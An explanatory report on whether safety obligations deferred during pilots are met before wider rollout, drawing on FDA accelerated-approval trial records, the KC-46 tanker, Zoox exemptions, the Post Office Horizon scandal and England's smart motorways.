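# Are safety obligations deferred during pilots met before scale-up?

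## What is a deferred safety obligation, and how can we tell whether it was met?

New products often reach a small group of people before they meet every safety requirement that will apply later. A hospital tries out software on one ward, or an AI company gives a model to a few customers, and someone promises to finish the remaining safety work before everyone else gets the product. That unfinished work is a deferred safety obligation. Whether people finish it in time is a factual question, but the answer depends a good deal on what counts as "in time".

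In May 2020 Britain's health service began piloting a phone app on the Isle of Wight before the app had gone through the service's usual checks. The app was meant to warn people who had been near someone with Covid-19. Health and council staff got it first, and all residents could download it from 6 May (Trendall, 2020, *ICO tells NHS to ‘collect minimum amount of personal data’*). In a statement carried by the news site DIGIT, a health department spokesperson promised that the app would go through "the normal assessment and approval process" after the island roll-out. On 8 May the UK privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), was still reviewing the pilot's data protection assessment, which sets out privacy risks and how they will be reduced. The regulator added in its *Statement in response to media enquiries about the Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2020) that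 this review was not an approval process.

The trial then ran into another problem: the app recognised only 4% of Apple phones, according to a post-mortem from the Society for Computers and Law (SCL). The government dropped it and, after further trials described in the Institute for Government's *Personal data and coronavirus*, launched a different app in England and Wales on 24 September. Because the first app never reached national use, the question of whether the department kept its promise about it never arose. A tally should therefore list that promise as neither kept nor broken.

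### Pilots, scale-up, gates and deadlines

In this report, a pilot is a use of a product or system that is limited in people, places, time or functions, and is meant to inform a decision on wider use. People also use the word more loosely. Devex's *How to 'pilot test' your program the right way* criticizes development aid workers for calling any small or early project a pilot, whether or not anyone intends it to grow.

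The last part of that definition is easy to neglect. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined pilots that tested more flexible arrangements between agencies and their grant recipients. It found that the agencies had no criteria for deciding whether, how and when to extend the arrangements more widely. Officials replied that it was too early to have any. They may have been right, but deferring a safety requirement during a pilot without such criteria is unwise, because nobody has set when the requirement must be met.

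Scale-up is the step from limited use to general or much wider use. Sometimes it has a clear date, like a national launch. Often it happens gradually, and then the size of the deployment is a better guide than its official name. Zoox, a company that Amazon owns, makes a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. It had 105 demonstration vehicles in the summer of 2026, when US regulators allowed it up to 5,000 over two years, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). The new fleet could be up to 48 times as large as the old one, even though one could call the new phase another pilot because the permission is temporary and capped.

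Two kinds of rule can tie an obligation to growth. A gate bars scale-up until a stated condition holds. A deadline sets a date by which an obligation is due but lets use continue in the meantime. In practice, a delay hurts the developer under a gate and users under a deadline. If a safety test runs six months late, a gate makes the developer wait six months to sell, whereas a deadline lets the developer go on selling while users go without whatever the test would have revealed.

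### Four ways of deferring, and who judges

Some rules exempt pilots as a class. The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) allows US federal agencies, under certain conditions, to run AI pilots of limited scale and duration without the usual minimum risk practices. Each agency's own chief AI officer certifies that a pilot may go ahead, so the person who approves the pilot works for the organisation that uses the system.

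A waiver is narrower. It is a formal decision that someone need not meet a requirement in a particular case, and the official who grants it is normally the judge. Zoox, for example, carried passengers under an earlier exemption that Claims Journal (2025) reported, but could not charge them until July 2026, as The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox just won the first US OK to charge for rides* explains. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), then exempted the vehicle from parts of eight safety standards, including those for brakes, rear visibility and crash protection, from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. It decided that the vehicle was, overall, at least as safe as one that complies with all eight standards, without asking whether Zoox would meet them by some later date. It can also update Zoox's operating authorisations as the technology matures. NHTSA is not the only judge, since paid rides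 still need state and local approval, as Funk and O'Neil (2026) noted.

A waiver like this one can end without the company ever complying. NHTSA is rewriting several of the standards involved, and its *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* suggests that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary after the rewrite. The requirement would then have changed before Zoox either met or broke it.

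A buyer can also accept something with known defects on the understanding that the seller will fix them. *FAR Overhaul*, a revised text of the US government's purchasing regulation, defines this "conditional acceptance" as accepting goods or services that fall short of the contract and that the contractor must correct by a specified date. The contracting officer, who is in charge of the purchase, makes the decision after technical staff advise that the item is safe to use. The officer should generally withhold enough money to cover the repair.

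The KC-46, an aerial refuelling tanker that Boeing builds for the US Air Force, shows how flexible such an arrangement can be. The Air Force accepted the first one in January 2019 with critical deficiencies, including trouble guiding the refuelling boom into place. It restricted some refuelling operations and withheld 20% of the price of each aircraft pending fixes, according to GAO's *KC-46 Tanker Modernization* (2019). In April 2020 the Air Force released $882 million of the withheld money to help Boeing with supply problems during the pandemic.

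Defense Department policy also set a gate, since it generally requires acceptable performance before a system enters full-rate production. The tanker had not shown it, but the programme reclassified later batches as "low-rate" production and went on buying, so formally the scale-up had not begun. GAO's *KC-46 Tanker* (2022) calculated that, under the plans at the time, the Air Force would buy at least 118 of the 175 production aircraft, about 67%, before it had finished testing the fixes. GAO's *Aerial Refueling Tankers* (2026) reports that the fleet had 103 of the tankers by early March 2026, and that officials had reported three critical deficiencies still open in February. The new camera system for the boom operators, which officials first expected by 2023, will start reaching aircraft in early 2028, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *KC-46 Plan Vows Readiness Boost but Vision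 System Slips to 2028*. A newer gate may be firmer, because senior leaders have said that Boeing must resolve the critical issues before the Air Force signs for 75 more tankers.

Finally, a developer may simply promise protections that do not yet exist. An AI company might release a model to a few users and say that its defences against misuse will be ready before general release. Unless a law or contract makes the promise binding, the company that wrote it can also revise it and judge whether it has been kept. The Isle of Wight app was close to this case, but its promise referred to an existing approval process with its own assessors.

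### Five outcomes

Whatever the route, a deferred obligation can end in one of five ways:

- **Met before scale-up.** The safety work was complete when wide use began.
- **Met late.** Somebody completed the work, but after wide use had begun.
- **Changed.** The responsible body rewrote, narrowed or replaced the requirement.
- **Unresolved or dropped.** Wide use began and the obligation is still open, or people stopped pursuing it.
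- **Never scaled.** The developer withdrew the product, or it stayed a pilot. Aid workers have a phrase for projects of this sort, "pilots to nowhere", and one veteran of the field told Devex that the problem had got worse.

Existing records rarely classify cases this way. One of the better schemes belongs to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which tracks studies that companies owe after a medicine goes on sale, including those due under accelerated approval, a route that lets companies sell a medicine on early evidence. FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* lists seven categories: pending, ongoing, delayed, terminated, submitted, fulfilled and released. "Fulfilled" means that the agency has reviewed the final report and is satisfied. "Released" means that the agency has freed the company from the obligation because the study is no longer feasible or would no longer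 be useful. The FDA measures delay against the original schedule, which is sensible because companies could otherwise avoid being marked late by resetting their own dates. But a study that falls behind in one phase and catches up in the next loses its "delayed" label, and no category records how widely doctors were prescribing the medicine when the results came in.

For pilots, that missing fact matters most. Suppose a service grows from 1,000 users to a million, and a safeguard due before the expansion arrives a year after it. A register would list the obligation as met, even though a million people had spent a year without the protection, which starting with 1,000 was meant to prevent. So even if every obligation is eventually met, we still need to check whether each was met before scale-up.

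### A worked count

The difference is large enough to change the answer to the report's question. In an invented example, 30 of 100 deferred obligations belong to pilots that never scale.

| Outcome (invented figures) | Number | Share of the 70 that scaled | Share of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met before scale-up | 35 | 50% | 35% |
| Met late | 20 | 29% | 20% |
| Changed | 5 | 7% | 5% |
| Unresolved or dropped | 10 | 14% | 10% |
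| Never scaled | 30 | – | 30% |

Among the 70 obligations whose pilots grew, developers met 35 (50%) before scale-up and another 20 late, for a total of 55 (79%). Counting the five changed obligations as met raises the total to 86%. As shares of all 100 obligations, 35% were met before scale-up and 55% were met eventually. Someone defending the system could therefore quote 79% and a critic 35%, and both figures would be calculated correctly.

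The right denominator for judging whether obligations are met before scale-up is 70, because the other 30 pilots never reached scale-up. Those 30 should still be reported separately. Some may have stopped because the product failed its safety checks, in which case the deferral worked as intended. Others will have run out of money, which isn't evidence about safety either way.

Only the eventual rate can still change. If developers meet all ten open obligations over the next two years, it will rise from 79% to 93%, while the share met before scale-up will stay at 50% because those expansions have already happened. An eventual rate is therefore hard to interpret without the date of the count, and recent pilots will tend to look worse than older ones because their developers have had less time.

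### Why the evidence is skewed

Few public registers of deferred safety obligations exist, so for most kinds of pilot nobody can say how many obligations there were. Even the FDA's public list is incomplete. Fulfilled and released entries stay on the website for at most a year, so a count on any given day will miss most of the work that companies finished long ago. Some entries also stay open for reasons other than neglect. Certain studies are possible only during a public health emergency and remain pending indefinitely without one (Federal Register, 2016).

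Missed obligations also get more attention than met ones, because campaigners and journalists have little reason to challenge or report on a programme that completes its assessment on time. Britain's national contact-tracing programme, which was separate from the Isle of Wight app and larger, started on 28 May 2020 without the full data protection assessment that the law required. The government conceded this after campaigners threatened legal action, according to ITPro's *UK gov admits Track and Trace scheme 'breaches GDPR'*.

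The invented count shows how much this could matter. Suppose investigators find all ten open obligations, half of the 20 late ones, and only seven of the 35 that developers met in time. From those 27 cases, they would conclude that developers meet 26% of obligations before scale-up, when the true figure is 50%.

Self-reporting can instead inflate the on-time rate. If developers report ten of the late cases as on time, the same 50% becomes 64%. The party that owes the work is often the main source on whether it is done. For instance, companies that owe studies to the FDA report each year on the status of those studies.

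Official records can be badly wrong even when no one is being dishonest. The FDA hired the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton to review the backlog of studies still open in September 2007. At the start, FDA figures listed 63% of them as pending, meaning not yet started, and 7% as delayed. After the first review, 14% were pending, 15% were delayed, 36% had final reports submitted, and 14% were fulfilled. Companies may have finished some of this work during the review, but most of the change seems to reflect poor record-keeping, which had hidden both completed and late studies.

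## How often are deferred obligations met where someone keeps count?

The best evidence comes from prescription medicines, because outside researchers can compare the FDA's deadlines with what companies did. The most useful records concern accelerated approval.

A company usually starts by testing its drug on people who have a serious disease and few other treatments. It measures something that changes sooner than survival, such as the size of a tumour, which researchers call a surrogate endpoint. If the FDA decides that the early result is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, it grants an accelerated approval and the company can start selling the drug. In return, the company must complete a confirmatory trial, by a date the FDA sets, to test whether patients do benefit. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the accelerated approval to a regular one. The FDA can withdraw the approval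 if the trial fails or the company never completes it. A drug can have several approvals, one for each disease or group of patients, and these can have different outcomes.

The route began in 1992 as a response to the HIV crisis, but companies now use it mostly for cancer drugs. Eight of the 17 new cancer medicines that the FDA approved in 2025 came through it.

Doctors across the country can prescribe a drug as soon as it has accelerated approval, so scale-up comes before the trial result, and these cases aren't pilots in the strict sense. The trial has a deadline, but sales don't have to wait for it. Under the five outcomes, even a company that finishes its trial on schedule has therefore met its obligation late. The figures show how companies behave when they can earn money from a product while the work is outstanding, but we can't infer from them what the same companies would do if sales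 had to wait.

The trials mainly test whether a drug works, but that is partly a safety question because many of these drugs are toxic. A patient who takes one that doesn't work is exposed to its harms without any benefit.

### How many trials finish on time?

On the best available count, about half of deferred obligations are met on time. Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome (2023), in *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval*, checked every trial that the FDA had required for accelerated approvals between January 2012 and July 2021 against the agreed deadlines. Of the 177 required trials, 100 were either complete or due by 15 September 2021, and 54 of those 100 were late.

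Companies had completed 27 of the 54 late trials, typically about a year after the deadline. In three cases they had instead withdrawn the drug for that use. The other 24 trials were still unfinished, with a median delay of 1.8 years so far.

Counting the other 46 trials as on time makes the companies' record look a little better than it was. Deshmukh and colleagues treated an obligation as fulfilled if the FDA had released the company from it, so some of the 46 may never have produced a result. The 100 trials also include some that companies finished before deadlines still in the future. These could only count as on time, and unfinished trials with future deadlines were excluded. Among trials that had fallen due, the late share must therefore have been at least 54%.

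Deadlines can also be generous. The median deadline was 3.5 years after approval, and the longest was 14. The FDA allowed nine years for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, according to *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents*. Its maker, Biogen, could have sold it for most of a decade without missing a deadline. Biogen instead chose to shut down the trial, with about 1,000 patients enrolled, and give up the approval, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes*.

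Cancer trials were late less often than trials for other diseases (39 of 84, against 15 of 16). But 14 of those 16 trials were for blood disorders, so the second figure is weak evidence about non-cancer trials in general.

*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites a lower figure from the US health department's inspector general, who reported in 2022 that 35 of 104 drugs with incomplete trials (34%) had passed their original completion dates. However, the 104 include trials that were not yet due and leave out trials that companies had finished late.

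### How many approvals become regular ones?

Most people who defend accelerated approval instead cite the conversion rate, the share of accelerated approvals that the FDA later converts to full approval. *Data-Driven Insights*, from Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that considers the programme vital, covers all 344 accelerated approvals from June 1992 to December 2024. The FDA had converted 189 of them (55%), 45 had been withdrawn, and 110 were still open. Ronnebaum's *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals*, a conference abstract from a consultancy, extends the count to December 2025 but leaves out vaccines, blood products, and gene and cell therapies. Its conversion rate is slightly higher, at 60%.

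Conversion rates vary much more among narrower studies. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* (Omae, Onishi and colleagues, 2022) found that 75% of non-cancer approvals up to May 2018 had converted to full approval. A later study of non-cancer products, described in AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* (2025), found that only 38% had. The two main studies of cancer drugs are *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) and *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025).

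| Study | Approvals counted | Converted | Withdrawn | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of Cancer Research | 344, all types, 1992–2024 | 55% | 13% | 32% |
| Ronnebaum | Most types, 1992–2025 | 60% | 14% | 26% |
| Omae and colleagues | 57, non-cancer, 1992–2018 | 75% | 7% | 18% |
| AJMC | 50, non-cancer, 2013–2024 | 38% | 6% | 56% |
| Tibau and colleagues | 166, cancer, 1992–2022 | 61% | 18% | 20% |
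| Liu and colleagues | 46, cancer, 2013–2017 | 63% | 22% | 15% |

Age explains much of the spread, because many recent approvals are too new to have an outcome. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* reports that 44 of 52 approvals from the first decade had converted, compared with 44 of 59 from the second and 51 of 167 from the third.

The mix of diseases matters too. Of the 57 approvals that Omae and colleagues studied, 23 were for HIV drugs, whose confirmatory trials could mostly rely on laboratory measures such as the amount of virus in the blood. The newer non-cancer group consists largely of vaccines and treatments for neurological and blood disorders. Their developers expected to take a median of 4.6 years to submit the confirmatory trials.

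Counting only closed cases also gives a much higher rate. In the Friends of Cancer Research count, 81% of the 234 approvals that had reached an outcome had converted. That rate describes finished cases fairly, but it mostly leaves out obligations that companies are neglecting, because those stay open. The group argues that most of the 110 open cases are on track because 87 were less than five years old. Age alone can't establish that, since a three-year-old approval may have a trial that is nearly complete or one that has yet to recruit anybody.

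Counting only conversions understates how many obligations were met, because a company that runs its trial and gets a disappointing answer has also done what it promised. Ronnebaum's breakdown of the withdrawals allows a rough correction: 8% of all approvals were withdrawn because the drug showed no clinical benefit, 3% because no one ran the trial, and 2% over safety. Adding the 8% to the 60% that converted suggests that companies have met about 68% of these obligations, all after wide sale began. They dropped about 3% outright, and 26% remain open.

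### Conversion and proven benefit

A conversion rate of about 60% is less reassuring than it sounds, because conversion often doesn't mean that patients live longer or feel better. Liu and colleagues examined 46 cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 29 of them (63%), but only 20 of the 46 drugs (43%) had improved survival or quality of life in a confirmatory trial. Nineteen had not, and seven had no results yet. So at least nine of the 29 conversions were for drugs without a proven benefit.

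The gap exists because the FDA also accepts surrogate endpoints in confirmatory trials. Among the 48 cancer conversions in the full study, which ran to 2023, 19 rested on longer survival, 21 on progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies), and seven on tumour shrinkage. The FDA granted one despite a negative trial. Outside cancer, ten of the 19 conversions that AJMC describes relied on surrogates, and seven products used the same endpoint that had supported their accelerated approval. Confirmatory trials are often designed around surrogates from the start. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* covers 38 drugs approved between 2012 and 2017, and for 23 of them every required confirmatory trial had a surrogate as its main measure.

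This practice can reasonably be defended, because survival is hard to measure when patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug once their cancer progresses. Many trials allow this, and the two groups then receive much the same treatment. Some of the 19 drugs that failed to show a benefit may therefore have one. The share of drugs that help somebody is probably higher than the 43% with a proven benefit, but the 63% still doesn't measure benefit.

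In 30 of the 48 cancer conversions, the regular approval covered a different use from the accelerated one, most often an earlier stage of treatment for the same cancer. Recruiting patients at that stage can be easier because they can't yet get the drug from their own doctors. Cliff, who co-wrote the study, warned in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) that testing a different group can leave important questions about the original patients unanswered, especially if the trial fails. He also pointed out that the FDA loses much of its leverage once it converts an approval, because getting further trials finished and withdrawing the drug both become harder.

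The FDA applied its standard flexibly to Elevidys, a gene therapy for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. In the confirmatory trial, treated children improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and children on placebo by 1.9, but the difference was not statistically significant. The FDA still converted the approval for children who could walk, citing gains on secondary measures such as the time taken to stand up. Several patients later died of acute liver failure. A register would record this obligation as met, just as it would if the trial had clearly succeeded.

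### Does it help to start the trial before approval?

Tibau and colleagues looked for features that predict how long conversion takes. They collected all 166 cancer approvals from 1992 to 2022 and followed them to August 2024. Their main analysis covers the 102 that had converted, which took a median of 3.1 years to do so.

The largest difference they found was between drugs whose confirmatory trial was already under way on the day of accelerated approval and drugs whose trial had not started. The median time to conversion was 2.78 years in the first group (81 cases) and 5.59 years in the second (21 cases). Including withdrawn drugs hardly changed the result (2.98 years against 5.98). The FDA's cancer data, reported in Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway*, show a smaller gap, with averages of 3 and 4.9 years. The two analyses draw on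 many of the same approvals, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent.

Drugs that carried the FDA's most serious safety warning also took longer to convert, at 4.61 years against 2.90 for the rest. Drugs whose early trials showed little benefit took 3.81 years, against 2.37 for the others. It is unfortunate that the drugs patients had most reason to doubt stayed unconfirmed the longest.

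It also makes the effect of an early start harder to isolate. A company with a promising drug may be more willing to pay for a second trial early, and a drug with a large effect tends to produce a clear result sooner. Either could make early trials look more helpful than they are. Tibau and colleagues compared each feature without adjusting for the others, so they can't rule out either explanation. They also excluded the 34 approvals that were still open, which presumably include some of the slowest trials.

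Part of the gap arises because time to conversion is counted from approval. Suppose a trial takes five years from the first patient to the FDA's decision. If it starts two years before accelerated approval, conversion comes three years after approval. If it starts a year after approval, conversion comes six years after. Starting earlier doesn't make the trial faster, but it does reduce the time patients spend taking an unconfirmed drug. If the company delayed its application to get the trial going, some of that reduction would come from patients getting the drug later.

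Still, an early start probably does speed up the trial itself. Once a drug is on sale, a doctor can prescribe it, while patients who join a trial risk getting a placebo or an older treatment. This makes recruitment harder, and patients already in the trial may leave. Drug companies told Kaltenboeck and colleagues that having trials under way at approval improves enrolment. I would be surprised if none of the association were causal, but I wouldn't expect the full 2.8 years from just making slower companies start sooner.

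### A gate at the start of the trial

In 2022, NPR found that 42% of outstanding confirmatory studies had begun a year or more after approval or had not begun at all, according to BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’?*. That December, Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA), which lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must now report progress about every 180 days instead of once a year. According to Pink Sheet's *FDA Panel to Consider Strategies for Timely Completion*, the law also gives the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing approval and makes neglecting the trial a prohibited act.

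The FDA defined "under way" in *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), which was still a draft in May 2026. A confirmatory trial must have a realistic completion date, the company's progress and plans must make timely completion likely, and the first patients must have enrolled. Where recruitment looks especially difficult, the agency may require full enrolment before approval. It may also make exceptions, such as for some very rare diseases or a vaccine trial that has to wait for an outbreak.

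FDORA therefore adds a precondition, but it covers only starting the trial, so companies can still sell the drug for years before anybody knows the result.

Early signs suggest that the FDA is using the power. In March 2024 it refused to approve odronextamab, a cancer drug from Regeneron, over enrolment in the confirmatory trials. Of the 11 new medicines that received accelerated approval in 2023, only one, a vaccine for a tropical disease, had no confirmatory study under way or complete, according to Pink Sheet. Tibau and colleagues found that 79% of the cancer drugs they studied, most of them approved long before the law, had a trial under way at approval. At that rate, about nine of the 11 would be expected to have one, so comparing the 2023 figure with the 42% that NPR found may overstate the improvement.

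In September 2025 the FDA made an exception for Forzinity, a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States. It granted the drug accelerated approval even though enrolment in the confirmatory trial was not due to begin until early 2026. The manufacturer had planned to pay for the trial by selling a voucher it would earn from the approval, so a strict requirement to begin enrolment first might have kept the drug from these patients altogether.

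It is too early to tell whether the law makes trials finish on time. If deadlines are still about 3.5 years long, the typical trial for a drug approved in 2023 was not due until 2026 or 2027.

### What happens when a medicine fails?

The most famous withdrawal was of Genentech's cancer drug Avastin as a treatment for advanced breast cancer. The FDA granted accelerated approval for this use in 2008, after a trial in which the drug delayed tumour growth but did not lengthen patients' lives. Genentech ran the further trials it owed, and four of them failed to confirm a benefit. They also showed that the treatment itself was causing additional deaths, which tumour measurements could not have revealed. These deaths help to explain why patients taking the drug lived no longer.

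In late 2010 the FDA proposed withdrawing the approval. Genentech appealed, and the drug remained available for breast cancer while the agency held public hearings. The FDA completed the withdrawal 11 months after proposing it and more than three years after the original approval. People whom Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed often named Avastin as an example of the system working as intended. They have a point, since the company did the trials and the regulator acted on them. But even when the system works as intended, patients can spend several years taking a drug that doesn't help them.

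Other cases took longer. Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, failed in a trial of about 1,700 women, and its withdrawal then took 30 months because the maker contested it. The only contested withdrawal since FDORA introduced a new procedure, that of the blood cancer drug Pepaxto, took seven months. That is encouraging, but one case can't show how long the new procedure will usually take.

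For cancer drugs in general, the median time from accelerated approval to withdrawal was 3.8 years in Tibau and colleagues' cohort. Liu and colleagues found that it fell from 9.9 years for drugs approved in 2013 to 3.6 years for those approved in 2017. Some of that fall is due to timing, because a drug approved in 2017 could not have been on the market for 9.9 years when they published in 2024. But the FDA has clearly become more active. It withdrew six cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021 and has withdrawn 25 since, mostly by asking companies to give them up voluntarily.

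Outside cancer, failed confirmatory trials have had fewer consequences. Omae and colleagues found nine such failures, affecting eight approvals. By January 2022, only one of those approvals had been withdrawn because of the failure, and that took 136 months. Three others were converted to full approval based on different trials, which seems fair. A company can also miss the deadline for confirmatory data and keep its approval. The FDA approved Exondys 51, another drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in 2016. Its maker missed the deadline, and the drug is still on sale.

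In all these cases the approval continues until somebody acts to end it. The European Union's version, conditional marketing authorisation, instead lasts one year, and a company that still owes data must apply to renew it. US rules for high-risk medical devices are closer to accelerated approval. The FDA can make a post-approval study a condition of approving a device, but hospitals can use the device while the study runs.

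*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* estimates that about 179,000 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, took cancer drugs while they were under accelerated approval, up to the end of 2020. About 143,000 of them took drugs for uses that the FDA later converted to regular approval. About 30,000, or one in six, took drugs for uses that were later withdrawn, and in 2020 alone the share was one in four.

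Doctors respond to negative trial results, which limits the harm somewhat. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, reported that use of the affected drugs fell after a negative confirmatory trial. But doctors can respond only once a trial has produced a result, so a late trial delays their response as well as the regulator's.

The same early access has also saved lives. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2022, accelerated approval of cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life. Keytruda, which greatly improved survival in advanced melanoma, reached patients about three years sooner than it would have otherwise, according to its manufacturer. Requiring every company to finish its confirmatory trial before selling a drug would have prevented the late obligations, but some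 of those patients would have died sooner.

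## What happened to known safety problems when public technology pilots expanded?

A government that pilots its own technology can keep the system at the first site until the supplier has fixed it, an option the FDA lacks once a drug is on sale. In three of the four programmes described here, officials knew of problems or open questions and expanded anyway, while the fourth has not expanded beyond its trial.

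These cases can't show how often this happens, because investigators mostly look at programmes that have gone wrong. But the records show, in more detail than the medicines data, how the people who are supposed to stop a known problem fail to do so.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

Horizon is the computer system on which British post offices record sales and keep their accounts. ICL Pathway, part of the company now called Fujitsu Services, supplied it. Self-employed people called subpostmasters run most branches. The Post Office held them responsible for shortfalls in their accounts, so they needed the figures to be right.

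In 1999 the Post Office tried Horizon in 300 working offices before a rollout to 18,000. Computer Weekly's *Post Office warned of Horizon software induced tragedy in 1999* describes a cautious plan to reach about 2,000 branches by Christmas, carry out a review, and then expand rapidly from January 2000.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Collection of Acceptance Incident Forms for various incidents* (1999) includes a form from the trial describing a cash account on which receipts did not equal payments. Staff first blamed the branch's switch to the new system, but the fault came back after the switch. In June, the subpostmasters' federation discussed the severe difficulties its members were having in the trial. Computer Weekly reported from the inquiry that feedback to the Post Office described the "difficulties and trauma" the software was causing.

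The Post Office did not have to take the system in this state. Its contract tied payments to progress with the rollout, and the two sides logged any fault that might hold up the rollout as an "acceptance incident". By mid-August the Post Office rated four incidents as high severity, according to papers circulated by Baines (1999) of the Post Office, but the two sides still disagreed about how serious various incidents were. On 20 August they agreed that Horizon had not achieved acceptance. They set out a programme of work to achieve it by 24 September, according to the *Second Supplemental Agreement*, which the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry published in 2025.

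They signed that agreement on 24 September, and the Post Office accepted the system with some of the work still to do. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's copy includes a clause headed "Suspension of Rollout", which applied if the supplier missed any of a list of criteria by 24 November. The agreement also dealt with Acceptance Incident 376, which concerned the integrity of the accounts, according to Computer Weekly. The Post Office had deferred the repairs but made the rollout conditional on them, which on paper was better protection than most of the pilots in this report had.

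The rollout resumed in January 2000. The Post Office needed to see inside the software to judge whether the faults were gone. In closing submissions to the inquiry, Post Office Limited argued that it couldn't, because the supplier had withheld design documents, its internal fault log and basic figures such as the number of bugs found in testing. According to the submissions, a briefing note for a meeting on 22 November, two days before the criteria fell due, recorded staff complaints that the "shutters" were coming down again. The submissions also cite an August 1998 Fujitsu task force that found significant deficiencies in the branch counter software and noted that new faults had been arriving faster than the team could clear them.

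The Post Office has an obvious interest in this version of events. Several Fujitsu witnesses had written that it knew much of what they knew, though some retreated from this under questioning, and one had named as the Post Office's representative a woman who worked for Fujitsu. But even if the Post Office's account is right, it explains only part of the decision. The Post Office had itself rated four incidents as severe and had feedback from 300 branches, so it could tell that the accounts were unreliable without seeing the supplier's fault log. It needed the log to confirm that they had become reliable, and it could have waited for that evidence.

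There is still no official finding on who decided that the conditions had been met, or on what evidence. The inquiry's first volume, from July 2025, covers the human impact and compensation. Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, wrote that the other five volumes, which will contain the inquiry's findings on the trial and rollout, were still months from completion. For now, the outcome is best classified as "unresolved". The High Court ruled in 2019 that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts, so the underlying problem had not gone away, whatever the parties recorded in January 2000.

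The Post Office treated shortfalls as theft or false accounting. About 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted, according to The Independent's *The key events leading up to Post Office inquiry report publication*. The Independent also reported that the inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people took their own lives as a result, and that around 10,000 people can claim compensation. By October 2026 the bill had passed £1.7 billion, with 87% of claims settled (Lloyd, 2026, in *Post Office scandal*).

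Cash accounts that didn't balance became dangerous because the Post Office later used Horizon's figures as evidence against people, though nobody in 1999 would have called them a safety defect. One witness from the project told the inquiry that the early problems should have been a "showstopper", and that subpostmasters who couldn't balance their books should have had the benefit of the doubt. Giving them the benefit of the doubt would have prevented most of the harm even if the software had stayed unchanged.

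### Smart motorways

England's smart motorways began with a pilot that opened in 2006 on the M42 near Birmingham. Drivers could use the hard shoulder as an extra lane at busy times, and anyone who broke down could pull into a refuge area, spaced about 500 metres apart. Journeys became more reliable, accidents fell, and ministers approved wider use.

From 2014 the Highways Agency opened stretches of motorway with a different design, "all lane running", in which the hard shoulder is a traffic lane all day and the refuges could be as much as 2.5 kilometres apart. At 60 miles an hour, a driver could take up to 93 seconds to reach the next refuge, compared with a maximum of about 19 seconds on the M42. In 2016 Parliament's transport committee objected that the government was presenting a radical change as a logical extension of earlier schemes.

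The outcome for refuge spacing is therefore "changed". No one had promised to keep the M42's spacing, but the pilot's good results came from a road that had it. When the agency relaxed the requirement for the expansion, it lost much of what it could have learned about safety from the pilot.

Wider spacing makes it more important to find stranded cars quickly. Stopped-vehicle detection uses roadside radar to alert a control room, which can close the lane with overhead signs. At the end of 2020 England had 168 miles of motorway with no hard shoulder, according to the BBC's *Smart motorways*, and most of those miles had opened without the radar. National Highways, the agency's successor, came under pressure to fit the radar everywhere after a series of fatal collisions, Motor Transport reported. The government paused the building of new all-lane-running schemes in January 2022 and cancelled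 the remaining plans in 2023.

National Highways had equipment on every existing stretch by the end of September 2022, six months early, but the roads regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, found that the radar detected 67.5% of stopped vehicles, below the company's own minimum of 80%. None of the five regions reached the minimum, according to Highways Magazine's *Smart motorway failings 'simply unacceptable'* (2022). There were also far too many false alarms. The faster pace seems to have made things worse. The regulator noted that it had given the company little chance to apply what it learned along the way.

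In *Safety on the Strategic Road Network is improving* (2022), the Office of Rail and Road confirmed that the company had met its installation targets, so the obligation looks complete on a register. The regulator also confirmed that the system was falling short.

The radar detected about 68% of stopped vehicles in 2022. The regulator gave National Highways until the end of June 2023 to improve, and the company made several software fixes. Detection rose to 89% in 2023 but slipped to 86% in 2024, Highways Magazine reported. The 2024 figure is less reliable because it comes from 12 locations instead of 21, partly because National Highways had to switch the radar off at many sites to build extra emergency areas, which restored another safeguard. Highways Magazine's *SVD performance worsening, new data suggests* reported that a third of the systems tested in 2024 still missed the minimum.

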